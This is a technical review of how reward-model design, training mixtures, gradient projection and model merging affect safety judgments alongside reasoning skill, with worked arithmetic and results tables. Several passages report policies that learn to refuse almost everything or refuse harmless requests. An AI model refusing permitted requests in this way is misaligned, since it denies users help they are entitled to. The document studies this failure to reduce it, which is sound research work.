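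In best-of-N sampling, a reward model's ranking errors can raise the rate of harmful answers above the policy's own rate. Suppose a policy complies with 5% of harmful requests, and the system picks the best of 16 answers. On prompts where the reward model scores compliance above refusal, the system returns a harmful answer if at least one of the 16 complies, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. On prompts where it scores refusal higher, the system almost always returns a refusal. If the reward model is wrong on 5% of prompts, the overall rate of harmful answers falls from 5% to 2.8%. If it is wrong on 15%, the rate rises to 8.4%.

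In this example, the reward model helps only if it is wrong on fewer than about 9% of harmful prompts. A difference of a few percentage points in safety accuracy can therefore determine whether best-of-N makes a system safer or more dangerous. Real effects will differ, because the calculation assumes that the reward model makes the same choice for all answers to a prompt and that every prompt is equally likely to elicit compliance. Malik and colleagues' best-of-N results include no safety task, so they cannot be used to test the calculation.

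The most relevant reinforcement learning result comes from *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trained tool-using agents with rewards based on either comparing pairs of whole action sequences or scoring each sequence separately. Switching from comparisons to separate scores lowered the agent's refusal rate on harmful tasks from 0.87 to 0.79. When the agent did not refuse, its harm score rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Its performance on harmless tasks also fell.

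The paper's explanation is that a single score cannot reliably distinguish an early refusal from a late stop after unsafe steps. The result is evidence that reward quality affects a policy's safety, but the comparison changes the form of the reward, so it does not isolate the effect of a drop in safety accuracy.

*Beyond SFT* trained three reasoning models on safety prompts using a reward model from the opposite end of the range, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2. It did not train a second set of policies against a weaker safety judge, so its results cannot show how much the high score mattered.

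Malik and colleagues trained policies against reward models with quite different safety scores. Two of these, built from the same starting model and Tulu data, scored 64.9 and 82.2 on RewardBench 2 safety. The policies trained against them with PPO averaged 60.2 and 59.6 across nine tasks, up from 54.1 before training. Only very bad reward models clearly hurt the policy. One with a benchmark average of 6.1, far below chance, lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

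The nine-task average does not show whether the two policies differ in safety. Training with the weaker judge could have made its policy comply with more harmful requests without changing the average. Giving both policies the same harmful and harmless requests would test this directly, but it would not isolate the effect of safety accuracy, because the two reward models also differ in overall accuracy.

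## Separate models, task grouping and added safety data

If mathematics training makes a reward model worse at judging safety, a developer can use a separate model to judge safety. Less drastic options are to keep one model and tell it which kind of judgment to make, or to add safety examples to its training data.

### Which tasks should share a model

Task grouping means deciding which tasks share a model and which get their own. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, studied it with five image tasks. They trained a network on each of the 31 possible subsets of tasks, then searched for the set of networks with the lowest total loss within a computing budget.

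The best groupings were hard to guess. Estimating depth and estimating the orientation of surfaces both concern three-dimensional shape, but training them together in a small network made them 0.5% worse on average. Surface orientation and edge detection, which look less alike, improved by 4.0% when trained together. Network size could reverse an effect. Edge detection did 35% worse when it shared the small network with object labelling, but 28% better when the two shared a larger one. Adding surface orientation improved the other task in 15 of 16 networks, while surface orientation itself tended to get worse.

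These results come from image networks, so they don't predict how mathematics and safety interact in a reward model. They suggest that a developer should measure the interaction at the intended model size. With three kinds of data (general, reasoning and safety), there are only seven non-empty subsets, so training a reward model on each is feasible. These would include both models missing from the Eurus experiment.

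Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, propose a cheaper method that needs only one training run on all tasks together. During the run, they take a trial step on task i and check how it changes the loss on task j:

affinity of i for j = 1 − (loss on j after the step) / (loss on j before the step).

A positive value means that training on task i helps task j. The method averages these values over the training run and groups the tasks that help each other most.

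Suppose the safety loss is 0.05 and the reasoning loss is 0.50. If a reasoning step raises the safety loss to 0.06, the affinity of reasoning for safety is 1 − 0.06/0.05 = −0.20. If a safety step raises the reasoning loss to 0.51, the affinity of safety for reasoning is −0.02. Both losses rose by 0.01, as expected for equal step sizes, since both changes depend on the same inner product. The first affinity is ten times the second only because the safety loss started at a tenth of the reasoning loss. If every safety pair had the same margin, that margin would have fallen from about 3.0 to 2.8, and no ranking would have flipped. A developer should therefore check accuracy and margins before acting on a strongly negative affinity for safety.

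On a large set of image tasks, the groupings that Fifty and colleagues found lowered the test loss by 10.0% compared with training everything together. Their method was also 11.6 times faster than a leading earlier one. They prove that choosing the partner with the higher affinity is best for one training step if the loss is convex, the gradients are equally long, and

cos(g_a, g_c) ≤ (η/4) · αβ/(β − α) − 1.

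Here g_a is the main task's gradient, g_c is the gradient of the partner with the lower affinity, and α and β are lower and upper bounds on the curvature of the main task's loss. They call these assumptions mild. But if β is ten times α, the right-hand side is at most −0.97 for the learning rates they allow, so the theorem applies only when the two gradients point in almost opposite directions. The support for affinity therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

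### Llama 2's two reward models

Developers of reward models have mostly separated tasks because they expected the tasks to conflict. For its Llama 2 chat models, for example, Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness (*Llama 2*, 2023). Both started from the same chat model but shared no weights after that. Helpfulness pairs still made up 10% of the safety model's training data, and the helpfulness model's data included some safety pairs.

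| Meta's test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Safety, one answer "significantly better" | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Helpfulness, one answer "significantly better" | 64.6 | 80.7 |

The overall safety scores are low partly because 82% of Meta's safety pairs contain two safe answers or two unsafe ones, which makes them hard to rank.

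Meta suggests that each model did best on its own kind of pair because the two objectives conflict. But each model also saw more data of its own kind, which would produce the same pattern without any conflict. Meta gives no results for a single model trained on all the data, so the table doesn't show that separate models were necessary. The helpfulness model was trained on a mix of both kinds of data with little emphasis on safety, and it trails the safety model by only 1.7 points on safety pairs overall.

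During reinforcement learning, the policy received the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it received the helpfulness score. The 0.15 threshold caught 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set.

With this design, a developer could merge a mathematics specialist into the helpfulness model without changing the safety model. But if the 55% figure held for untagged prompts, the helpfulness model would set the reward for 45% of unsafe answers to those prompts. A loss of safety judgment in that model would therefore still affect the policy.

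A threshold also requires scores that can be interpreted on their own, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not provide. Meta added a loss term that trains the safety model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe answers scoring below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Merging a specialist into the safety model could undo this gain without lowering benchmark accuracy. For example, if the merge raised every score by the same amount, the rankings would stay the same, but fewer unsafe answers would fall below the threshold.

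### The cost model in Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the labels as well as the models. Crowdworkers compared the same two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe. A reward model learned from the helpfulness labels and an independent "cost model" from the harmlessness labels. A higher cost C means more harm, and the cost model's loss for a pair is

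loss = −log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s(worse) · C(worse)) − log σ(s(better) · C(better)),

where "worse" is the more harmful answer, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. This is the Eurus loss for reasoning pairs, except that both answers in a pair can belong on the same side of zero. For example, if two unsafe answers cost 3 and 1, the loss is 0.49. Costs of 1 and −1 rank them equally well, but the loss is 1.75 because the second answer is on the wrong side of zero.

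Reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The algorithm increases the weight on cost when the average cost is too high and reduces that weight when the average is low enough. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to Dai and colleagues' test prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%. A limit on the average still allows individual failures. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also notes that the method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model is safe.

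Dai and colleagues also trained a policy conventionally, from a single overall preference label. Crowdworkers agreed with each other less often on that label (61.7%) than on helpfulness (69.0%) or safety (66.5%). The policy became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The two approaches differed in labels, number of models and training method, so the comparison can't show how much separate weights contributed.

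Safe RLHF also tested keeping both models but combining their scores with a fixed weight. None of the seven fixed weights tried did as well as the adjustable one, so some of the method's benefit comes from how it combines the scores.

### One model with several kinds of score

Every extra reward model makes reinforcement learning slower and more expensive. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a single "conditional" reward model that uses the same weights, including the scalar head, for every domain. The model gets a different system prompt for each kind of data, such as dialogue, code or mathematics, and learns to score accordingly. During reinforcement learning, it gets the prompt that matches the query's domain.

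The model's loss also gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks confidently. If the model assigns the chosen answer a 95% chance of being better, the pair's loss is 1% of what it would be under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Safety pairs with wide margins should therefore do even less to prevent drift than they would under that loss.

ArmoRM, the model introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), has a shared body but separate outputs. The body comes from a finished Bradley–Terry reward model and is frozen. A new linear layer gives each answer 19 scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and verbosity. A small gating network sets the weight of each score based on the prompt, and the weights sum to 1. Because the body is frozen, learning to rate one quality cannot damage the features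 that another relies on, but this training also cannot teach the body any new mathematics.

*MiCRo* (2025) also combines several scoring heads according to context. The table compares each design with a single-score alternative. The InternLM2 figures come from its own test sets for harmlessness and mathematics. The others are RewardBench scores.

| Design | Safety, single | Safety, new design | Reasoning, single | Reasoning, new design |
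|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, system prompts | 72.5 | 73.2 | 72.1 | 77.2 |
| ArmoRM, 19 scores and a gate | 87.8 | 92.2 | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| MiCRo, several heads | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 93.2 |

All three designs improved reasoning, and none made safety noticeably worse. But only ArmoRM clearly improved safety over its baseline, the single-score model whose body it reuses. Wang and colleagues trained the new layer on eight datasets and the gate on ten, so the gain may come from the additional data. They could have tested this by training a single new head on the same frozen body with the same data. MiCRo's heads were trained on data that included the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, but safety accuracy changed by only about one pair in 740. If sharing one score had limited these models' safety judgments, the system prompts and extra heads should have helped more.

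### Deciding which score counts

All these designs need a way to decide how much safety matters for a given prompt, and this decision can be wrong even if every score is right. Suppose a harmful answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.2 and 0.95. If a gate gives safety 80% of the weight, the harmful answer scores 0.26 overall and the refusal 0.80. If the request looks like chemistry homework and the gate gives safety only 10%, the harmful answer scores 0.82 and the refusal 0.28. InternLM2's design has a similar weakness because a harmful request that looks like a coding task could receive the coding prompt.

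*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a reward that depends less on classifying the request. The reward penalises unsafe content in the answer according to how severe it is, and gives credit for both direct and indirect help. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details can score higher than either a refusal or full compliance. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than o3 on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, but the two models differ in many other ways.

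In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared separate rewards with a single one more directly. They trained a small language model to reason about safety before answering. In their main recipe, a moderation tool scored answers to harmful prompts and a general preference reward model scored answers to harmless ones. Using the preference model for both gave nearly the same trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Separate rewards mainly let them reach a wider range of balances between the two, including safer policies that refused more often. This suggests that separate rewards give developers more control but need not improve the trade-off.

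Training a policy with a safety model as the only reward can make the policy useless. When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts with the safety reward, their model learned to refuse almost everything, because any harmless text received the full reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the same problem when a guard model is the only reward. In that work, adding a helpfulness model and a penalty for refusing prevented the problem, and the policy's safety score still rose from about 60 to over 97.

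### Safety models and technical harm

A separate safety model may also lack knowledge it needs. A script that copies files to a remote server could be a backup tool or a way to steal data, and a reward model that cannot follow the code has to judge by the surrounding words. If mathematics and code data teach a reward model to follow technical content, training the safety model without that data could make it worse at recognising technical harm.

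No experiment here tests this on a reward model. The closest evidence is about policies. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports that training a policy on complex tasks after safety training tended to make it less safe, but that a more capable model handled safety better in complex situations. Its training therefore began with general ability, then covered safety and general ability together.

A developer can also give the safety judge more information. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate safety "teacher" model trained with rewards from a judge of refusals. The judge receives the intent behind a disguised request, or the unsafe action in a task with tools. This helps during training, when the developers know the intent, but a reward model that filters real users' requests would not have that information.

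In the task grouping method of Fifty and colleagues, a network can train on one task to improve at others, while a different network makes the final predictions for that task. Meta trained its safety model in a similar way, with helpfulness pairs as 10% of the data, and this made the model more accurate when both answers were safe. A safety model could also train on code pairs while another model scores the code. To know whether this would help, developers would have to measure how training on code affects the model's safety judgments.

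### Adding safety data

Adding safety pairs takes less work than any of these designs because it needs no second model and no rule for combining scores. Even a small number of pairs can have a large effect, as when the 3,000 UltraSafety pairs changed Eurus's safety score by 13 points. A developer who merges in a specialist model would have to add a short training stage afterwards to use such pairs.

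What the model learns depends on which answers the pairs mark as chosen. If the refusal is chosen in every safety pair, the model can bring the loss close to zero by scoring refusals higher in general. If the helpful answer is chosen in 10% of the pairs, the lowest loss it can reach this way is 0.33, and if it is chosen in half of them, 0.69, the same as guessing. To get a lower loss, the model has to distinguish requests that should be refused from those that should be answered.

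Some developers have recently built their data this way. The reward-model data for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) include a safe and an unsafe answer for each harmful prompt, and a helpful answer and an unnecessary refusal for each harmless prompt. *Command A* (2025) describes splitting a language model's safety data into examples where it should refuse and examples where it should answer, so that the developers could balance them separately.

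Studies of policies show that without this balance, models can refuse harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that adding examples of refusals to harmful requests made two language models resist over 90% of attacks, but also refuse more than 20% of requests that only looked harmful. In *Llama 2*, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and gradually added up to 100,000 safety examples. Average helpfulness stayed constant, and even with all the safety data, the policy wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Wrong refusals were much more common on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for the recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack", so an average over ordinary prompts would have hidden the problem.

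In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 harmless examples built from innocent phrases in the harmful training prompts reduced unnecessary refusals more than about 22,000 general instructions did. The wording of the safe answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models trained on explanations of why a request is harmful refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements, at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples. For a reward model, the equivalent of the 248 matched examples would be harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, with the helpful answer marked as chosen.

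Developers still use both shared and separate reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs and a separate safety model trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses one reward model for harmful prompts and another, based on refusals, for harmless ones. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) instead uses a single text-reasoning reward model on a mixture of prompts that includes safety data.

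When safety falls because the training mixture contains too little safety data, adding balanced safety data is the better remedy to try first. In Su and colleagues' experiment, adding safety pairs more than reversed the decline, with little loss in mathematics. A separate model is better if safety still falls at every reasonable share of safety data, or if the developer expects to update the reasoning skill often and wants the safety scores to stay fixed. Neither remedy resolves contradictory labels, such as attack code labeled as preferred in one dataset and rejected in another. With two models, the contradiction shows up in the rule that combines their scores, where the developer can at least see it and decide which label should take priority.

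## Gradient projection and selective merging

Gradient projection and selective merging are meant to keep a new skill and safety in the same weights. Gradient projection changes each training step so that learning one task does less harm to the other. Selective merging combines only some parts of the task vectors of models that are already trained. The evidence for both comes from language models that write answers and from image and translation models. None of the studies below tested a reward model's safety judgments.

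### Projecting out the conflict

Yu and colleagues call their method PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". At each step, PCGrad computes a separate gradient for each task. If the inner product of two gradients is zero or positive, it leaves them alone. If the inner product is negative, it removes from each gradient the component that points against the other. For the reasoning gradient, this gives

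g_r′ = g_r − (g_r · g_s / |g_s|²) g_s.

In the earlier example, g_s = (2, 1) and g_r = (−2, 2), so their inner product is −2 and |g_s|² is 5. The projected reasoning gradient is (−2, 2) + 0.4 · (2, 1) = (−1.2, 2.4). Its inner product with the safety gradient is zero, so an update using it no longer raises the safety loss to first order. Projection removes a share of the reasoning gain equal to the squared cosine between the two original gradients. Here that share is 0.1, so 90% of the gain remains. At a cosine of −0.9, projection would remove 81%.

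PCGrad also projects the safety gradient, which becomes (1.5, 1.5), and adds the two results. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a one-sided version for language models, which projects only the new task's gradient and then adds the unprojected safety gradient, multiplied by a chosen weight. The table shows the first-order effects of one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

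| Update | Direction | Change in safety loss | Change in reasoning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning gradient | (−2, 2) | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Projected reasoning gradient | (−1.2, 2.4) | 0 | −0.72 |
| Plain sum of both gradients | (0, 3) | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| PCGrad | (0.3, 3.9) | −0.45 | −0.72 |
| One-sided projection, safety weight 1 | (0.8, 3.4) | −0.50 | −0.52 |

PCGrad seems to do better than the plain sum on both tasks, but its step is 30% longer. If the steps were the same length, PCGrad would lower the safety loss by 0.35 and the reasoning loss by 0.55, so it mostly shifts the balance towards safety.

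The shift is larger when the safety gradient is short. Suppose the safety gradient is (0.2, 0.1), a tenth of its previous length, because the reward model already ranks its safety pairs well. The plain sum now raises the safety loss, while PCGrad still lowers it slightly. To first order, PCGrad with two tasks never raises either loss. So when the two gradients conflict, it also limits how much the longer one dominates.

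The guarantee has several gaps. It ignores curvature. With the curvatures of 10 and 1 used earlier, the projected reasoning step still raises the safety loss by 0.10. The unprojected step raises it by 0.42, of which 0.22 comes from curvature. At a minimum of the safety loss, the safety gradient is zero, so PCGrad detects no conflict and leaves the reasoning step unchanged. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale each weight's update after the projection, which can bring back some of the conflict with the safety gradient.

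PCGrad can also stall when labels contradict each other. If the preferred response to a prompt is a refusal in one dataset and the attack code in another, the two gradients for that pair point in exactly opposite directions. Both projections are then zero, so PCGrad makes no update at any margin, whereas ordinary training would move towards the margin that best fits the mix of labels. Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad can stop where the gradients are exactly opposite, even when both losses are convex. They consider this unlikely in practice because random batches rarely produce such gradients.

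### Projection module by module

PCGrad can miss a conflict within one module if it uses a single inner product for the whole network. If the product is −3 in one module and +4 in another, the total is +1 and PCGrad makes no change. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies PCGrad separately to each module, such as the attention or feed-forward block of one layer.

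They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and general chat. The table's overall average also includes tests of instruction following and general knowledge.

| Training | Llama, maths | Llama, chat | Llama, overall | Qwen, maths | Qwen, chat | Qwen, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| PCGrad on the whole model | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
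| PCGrad by module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

Nearly all of the overall gain comes from PCGrad. Applying it module by module added only 0.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen, though it added 2.3 on Llama when Cai and colleagues included instruction following as a third training task. The chat results vary widely between tests. On Llama, whole-model PCGrad raised one chat score from 21.5 to 48.3 and lowered another from 15.0 to 2.3.

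Cai and colleagues did not test safety. Their only reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored the chat answers and did not change during training.

### The weighted-sum objection

The simplest alternative to projection is to minimise a weighted sum of the losses and tune the weights. For a reward model, this can mean trying different proportions of safety pairs in the training data. If the losses are convex, tuning the weights can reach every trade-off where neither task can improve without harming the other, so no other method can do better. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so experiments are needed to find out whether projection does better than tuned weights.

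Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into French and a second language. They used weighted sums of the two task losses, varying French's share from 10% to 90%, and compared the results with PCGrad and several other specialised methods. With Chinese or German as the second language, every specialised method fell on the same trade-off curve as the weighted sums.

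The arithmetic above suggests why. PCGrad's update in the example, (0.3, 3.9), equals 1.4 times the safety gradient plus 1.25 times the reasoning gradient. With two tasks, PCGrad always uses a weighted sum of the two gradients and recalculates the weights at each step. Xin and colleagues tracked these weights and found that they barely changed in most runs, so fixed weights could work about as well.

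The Romanian experiment is the most relevant to safety data because one task had far less data than the other, with about 610,000 examples for Romanian and 41 million for French. A 30:70 mix gave better test results on both languages than any specialised method. The specialised methods ended up with nearly equal weights, which worked poorly for the small dataset.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that no specialised method consistently beat an equally weighted sum of the task losses once they added standard regularisation, such as dropout or early stopping. They suspect that many of these methods help mainly by reducing overfitting.

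Projection also slows training. Calculating separate gradients cut Xin and colleagues' training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained with a weighted sum, ran slightly faster than that and improved both languages. Xin and colleagues also warn that weak tuning can create false gains. Choosing from only three learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed.

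### Newer tests on language models

Cai and colleagues provide some evidence against this objection, but not enough to rule it out. They tried other mixes of mathematics and chat data only on Qwen, where even a mix with 90% mathematics did worse at mathematics than training on mathematics alone. This shows that sharing a model between the two tasks hurts its performance at mathematics, but not that PCGrad beats the best mix.

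In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. They applied a projection method, PCGrad, when the two gradients conflicted, and reduced the influence of the longer one when the gradients agreed. For example, if one gradient is nine times as long as the other, their method moves the ratio part of the way towards three.

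Balancing gradients that agree and projecting those that conflict gave average scores of 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for harmlessness over three test sets. The standard method, which adds the rewards before computing an update, scored 5.11 and 6.41. Most of the improvement came from the balancing, which suggests that one objective dominating the other was a bigger problem than the two conflicting. However, the main comparison does not include a range of fixed weights, so a well-tuned weighted sum might have closed the gap.

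*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) also supports handling conflicts explicitly. Its method combines weighting with conflict handling by searching for an update that avoids conflict while respecting user-chosen weights. The paper reports better trade-offs in safety alignment than earlier methods that train directly on preference pairs.

Projection changes little when gradients are nearly orthogonal. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) makes this point about models that both interpret and generate images. When the cosine is near zero, PCGrad reduces to summing the gradients and does not correct any difference in their lengths. Bhandari and colleagues found nearly orthogonal gradients between helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF, even though each objective still damaged the other. PCGrad would probably have made little difference there.

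### Projecting a finished specialist

Developers can also apply projection to a specialist's task vector before merging, which requires a direction in weight space that represents safety. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, describe two ways earlier work found such a "safety vector". One takes the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment, the training that teaches it to behave safely. The other fine-tunes an aligned model on harmful data and takes the difference between the weights of the two versions. For a reward model, the natural equivalent would be the change in weights caused by training on safety pairs.

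In the earlier averaging example, the specialist's vector was five times as long as the reward model's and partly opposed to it (a cosine of −0.3), and λ was 0.35. Plain averaging kept only 13% of the reward model's learning. Removing the opposed component from the specialist's vector before averaging would raise this to 65% and shorten that vector by only 5%.

Projection cannot raise the figure above 65%, because averaging still shrinks the reward model's own task vector. Projection also leaves the sideways movement at 167% of that vector's length. If projection restored most of a reward model's lost safety accuracy, that would be good evidence that opposition caused the loss, whereas dilution or the sideways movement would be more likely causes if it restored almost none.

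Projection works well only if safety occupies directions that other skills do not need, and the evidence for this is weak. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues against it. It also cites two earlier lines of work in which models became less safe during fine-tuning even though the weights identified as important for safety were frozen.

Other work that the paper reviews suggests that safety has some structure within a model. Removing one direction from a model's activations can stop it from refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction can make it refuse harmless ones. But another study found several such directions, and a direction in activations is not the same as a separate set of weights. Springer and colleagues found that safety is sensitive to a few directions in weight space, which is compatible with these findings because other skills may depend on the same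 directions. Removing them from a specialist's task vector would then protect safety but weaken the skill.

### Choosing which weights to merge

*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selects individual weights instead of directions. For each task, it scores a weight by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss on examples of that task and taking the absolute value. It does this in both the base model and the fine-tuned model, and selects only the weights that score highly in both. Weights selected for more than one task, or for none, keep their base-model values in the merged model.

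*ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also gives each task its own weights but selects them differently. It takes the weights with the largest gradients on safety examples for safety, and those with the smallest gradients on reasoning examples for reasoning. Yang and colleagues chose this rule after adding parts of a reasoning model's task vector to its base model. Adding the 10% of entries with the smallest gradients was enough to reach 83% on GSM8K, while adding those with the largest gradients made the model collapse.

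That result may be because gradients shrink once a model has fitted its training data, so even an important weight can have a small gradient. Using gradients to find the weights that matter for safety has the same problem, since a model that already refuses reliably may have small gradients on those weights.

The table compares the merged models with the two models they were made from. The harmful answer rate is the percentage of HarmBench requests that produced a harmful answer. The skill tests are GSM8K for mathematics and reasoning, and MBPP, a set of Python problems, for code.

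| Merge | Harmful: safer model | Harmful: specialist | Harmful: merged | Skill: safer model | Skill: specialist | Skill: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED-Merging, Llama 3 8B, maths | 21.5 | 42.0 | 21.0 | 81.1 | 79.0 | 49.9 |
| LED-Merging, Llama 3 8B, code | 21.5 | 61.3 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 33.6 | 47.2 |
| LED-Merging, Mistral 7B, maths | 54.8 | 46.0 | 16.0 | 50.2 | 75.4 | 50.3 |
| ReasonAny, Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 8 | 46 | 8 | 69.4 | 87.2 | 86.3 |

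(For Mistral, "safer model" means the chat model, although it gave more harmful answers on this test than the mathematics specialist.)

LED-Merging protects safety in all three cases. It mostly fails to transfer mathematics, although it transfers code much better. The Llama merge is about 30 points worse on GSM8K than either of its parents, and the Mistral merge is no better than the chat model it started from. According to the paper's abstract, the method preserves 95% of performance, with 52.4% on GSM8K given as an example. That score comes from a merge that also includes the code model, and it is only 66% of the mathematics specialist's score.

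ReasonAny matches the safer model on HarmBench and nearly matches the reasoning model on GSM8K, but it does worse on harder math problems. It scores 69.4 on Math500, below both the safer model (74.0) and the reasoning model (86.2), and 33.3 on AIME 2024, where the reasoning model scores 60.0.

Yang and colleagues also tried LED-Merging on the same Qwen models. The merged model gave harmful answers to 36% of HarmBench requests and scored 72.5 on GSM8K. Two of the researchers also co-wrote the LED-Merging paper, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the harmful answers. LED-Merging's safety results may not carry over to other models.

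Low rates of harmful answers can also be misleading. In the same comparison, a TIES merge gave harmful answers to 2% of HarmBench requests, but it solved less than 1% of the GSM8K problems because its output had collapsed. The LED-Merging models still work, but they lost some mathematical skill, which makes it harder to tell whether their low rates reflect preserved safety judgment or general damage. HarmBench also contains no harmless requests, so these results do not measure whether the models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

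### Adding and averaging whole task vectors

MergeAlign makes no selection at all. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, treat the whole difference between a base model and its chat version as the safety-relevant part. They add this and the specialist's task vector to the base model, both at full strength:

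θ(merged) = θ₀ + τ(specialist) + τ(chat).

Nothing shrinks in this sum, so dilution cannot occur. When Thakkar and colleagues tried weights below 1, the results got worse.

Farn and colleagues fine-tune an aligned chat model on a new task, then average its weights with those of the original model. This keeps a share λ of the fine-tuning and undoes the rest. Halving the change in the weights halves the first-order damage to safety and cuts the damage from curvature to a quarter. The new skill can survive if most of it came from the early part of the change.

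In the next table, the harmful answers for MergeAlign are responses to prompts that people wrote to provoke such answers. Those for interpolation are responses to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Each skill has its own test, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Method and skill | Harmful: chat model | Harmful: specialist | Harmful: merged | Skill: chat model | Skill: specialist | Skill: merged |
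|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MergeAlign, medicine | 1.2 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 61.3 |
| MergeAlign, finance | 1.2 | 47.1 | 2.1 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 74.1 |
| Interpolation, Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Interpolation, Llama 3 8B, code | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Interpolation, Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 9.1 | 17.9 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 65.9 | 67.0 |

MergeAlign almost fully restored refusals in the medical and financial models with almost no loss of skill. But these skills are mostly knowledge, and the result did not extend to mathematics. When Thakkar and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both safety and mathematical skill declined. Merging made a code model safer with little loss of skill. Dropping half of the task vectors' entries with DARE helped the mathematics merge somewhat but did not solve the problem.

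They suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to weight changes. The mathematics model's task vector might also have been much longer than the others. If so, adding it at full strength would move the merged model far from the chat model. They give no vector lengths for this merge to test this second explanation.

Interpolation recovered 54% to 71% of the lost safety in these three cases, and the merged models were slightly better at the new skill than the fine-tuned ones. Farn and colleagues averaged the results over three training runs and chose λ by measuring the new skill on separate validation data, so they did not tune it to the safety tests. Fine-tuning lasted at most 500 steps with LoRA, so the weights had not moved far, and the benefit may be smaller after longer training.

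The method is easy to try on a reward model that has been trained on extra mathematics pairs, because the developer still has the earlier version. It is less useful for a merge like the one in *DogeRM*, where lowering λ already moves the weights back towards the original reward model.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The four routes to interference call for different remedies, and each of these methods leaves at least one of them open.

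| Method | Opposition | Dilution | Dominance | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad, whole model or by module | Removes it to first order | Does not apply, as there is no averaging | Helps only if gradients conflict | Needs safety pairs, which may be enough by themselves |
| Projecting a task vector | Removes it along the chosen directions | No help | Little help | No help |
| LED-Merging and ReasonAny | Keep the tasks' changes in separate weights | Avoid averaging but drop many changes | Limit it by dividing up the weights | No help |
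| MergeAlign | No help | Avoids it | No help | No help if the chat model lacks safety training |
| Interpolation with earlier weights | Reduces it | Weakens the new skill instead | Shortens the new task's change | Recovers only what the earlier model knew |

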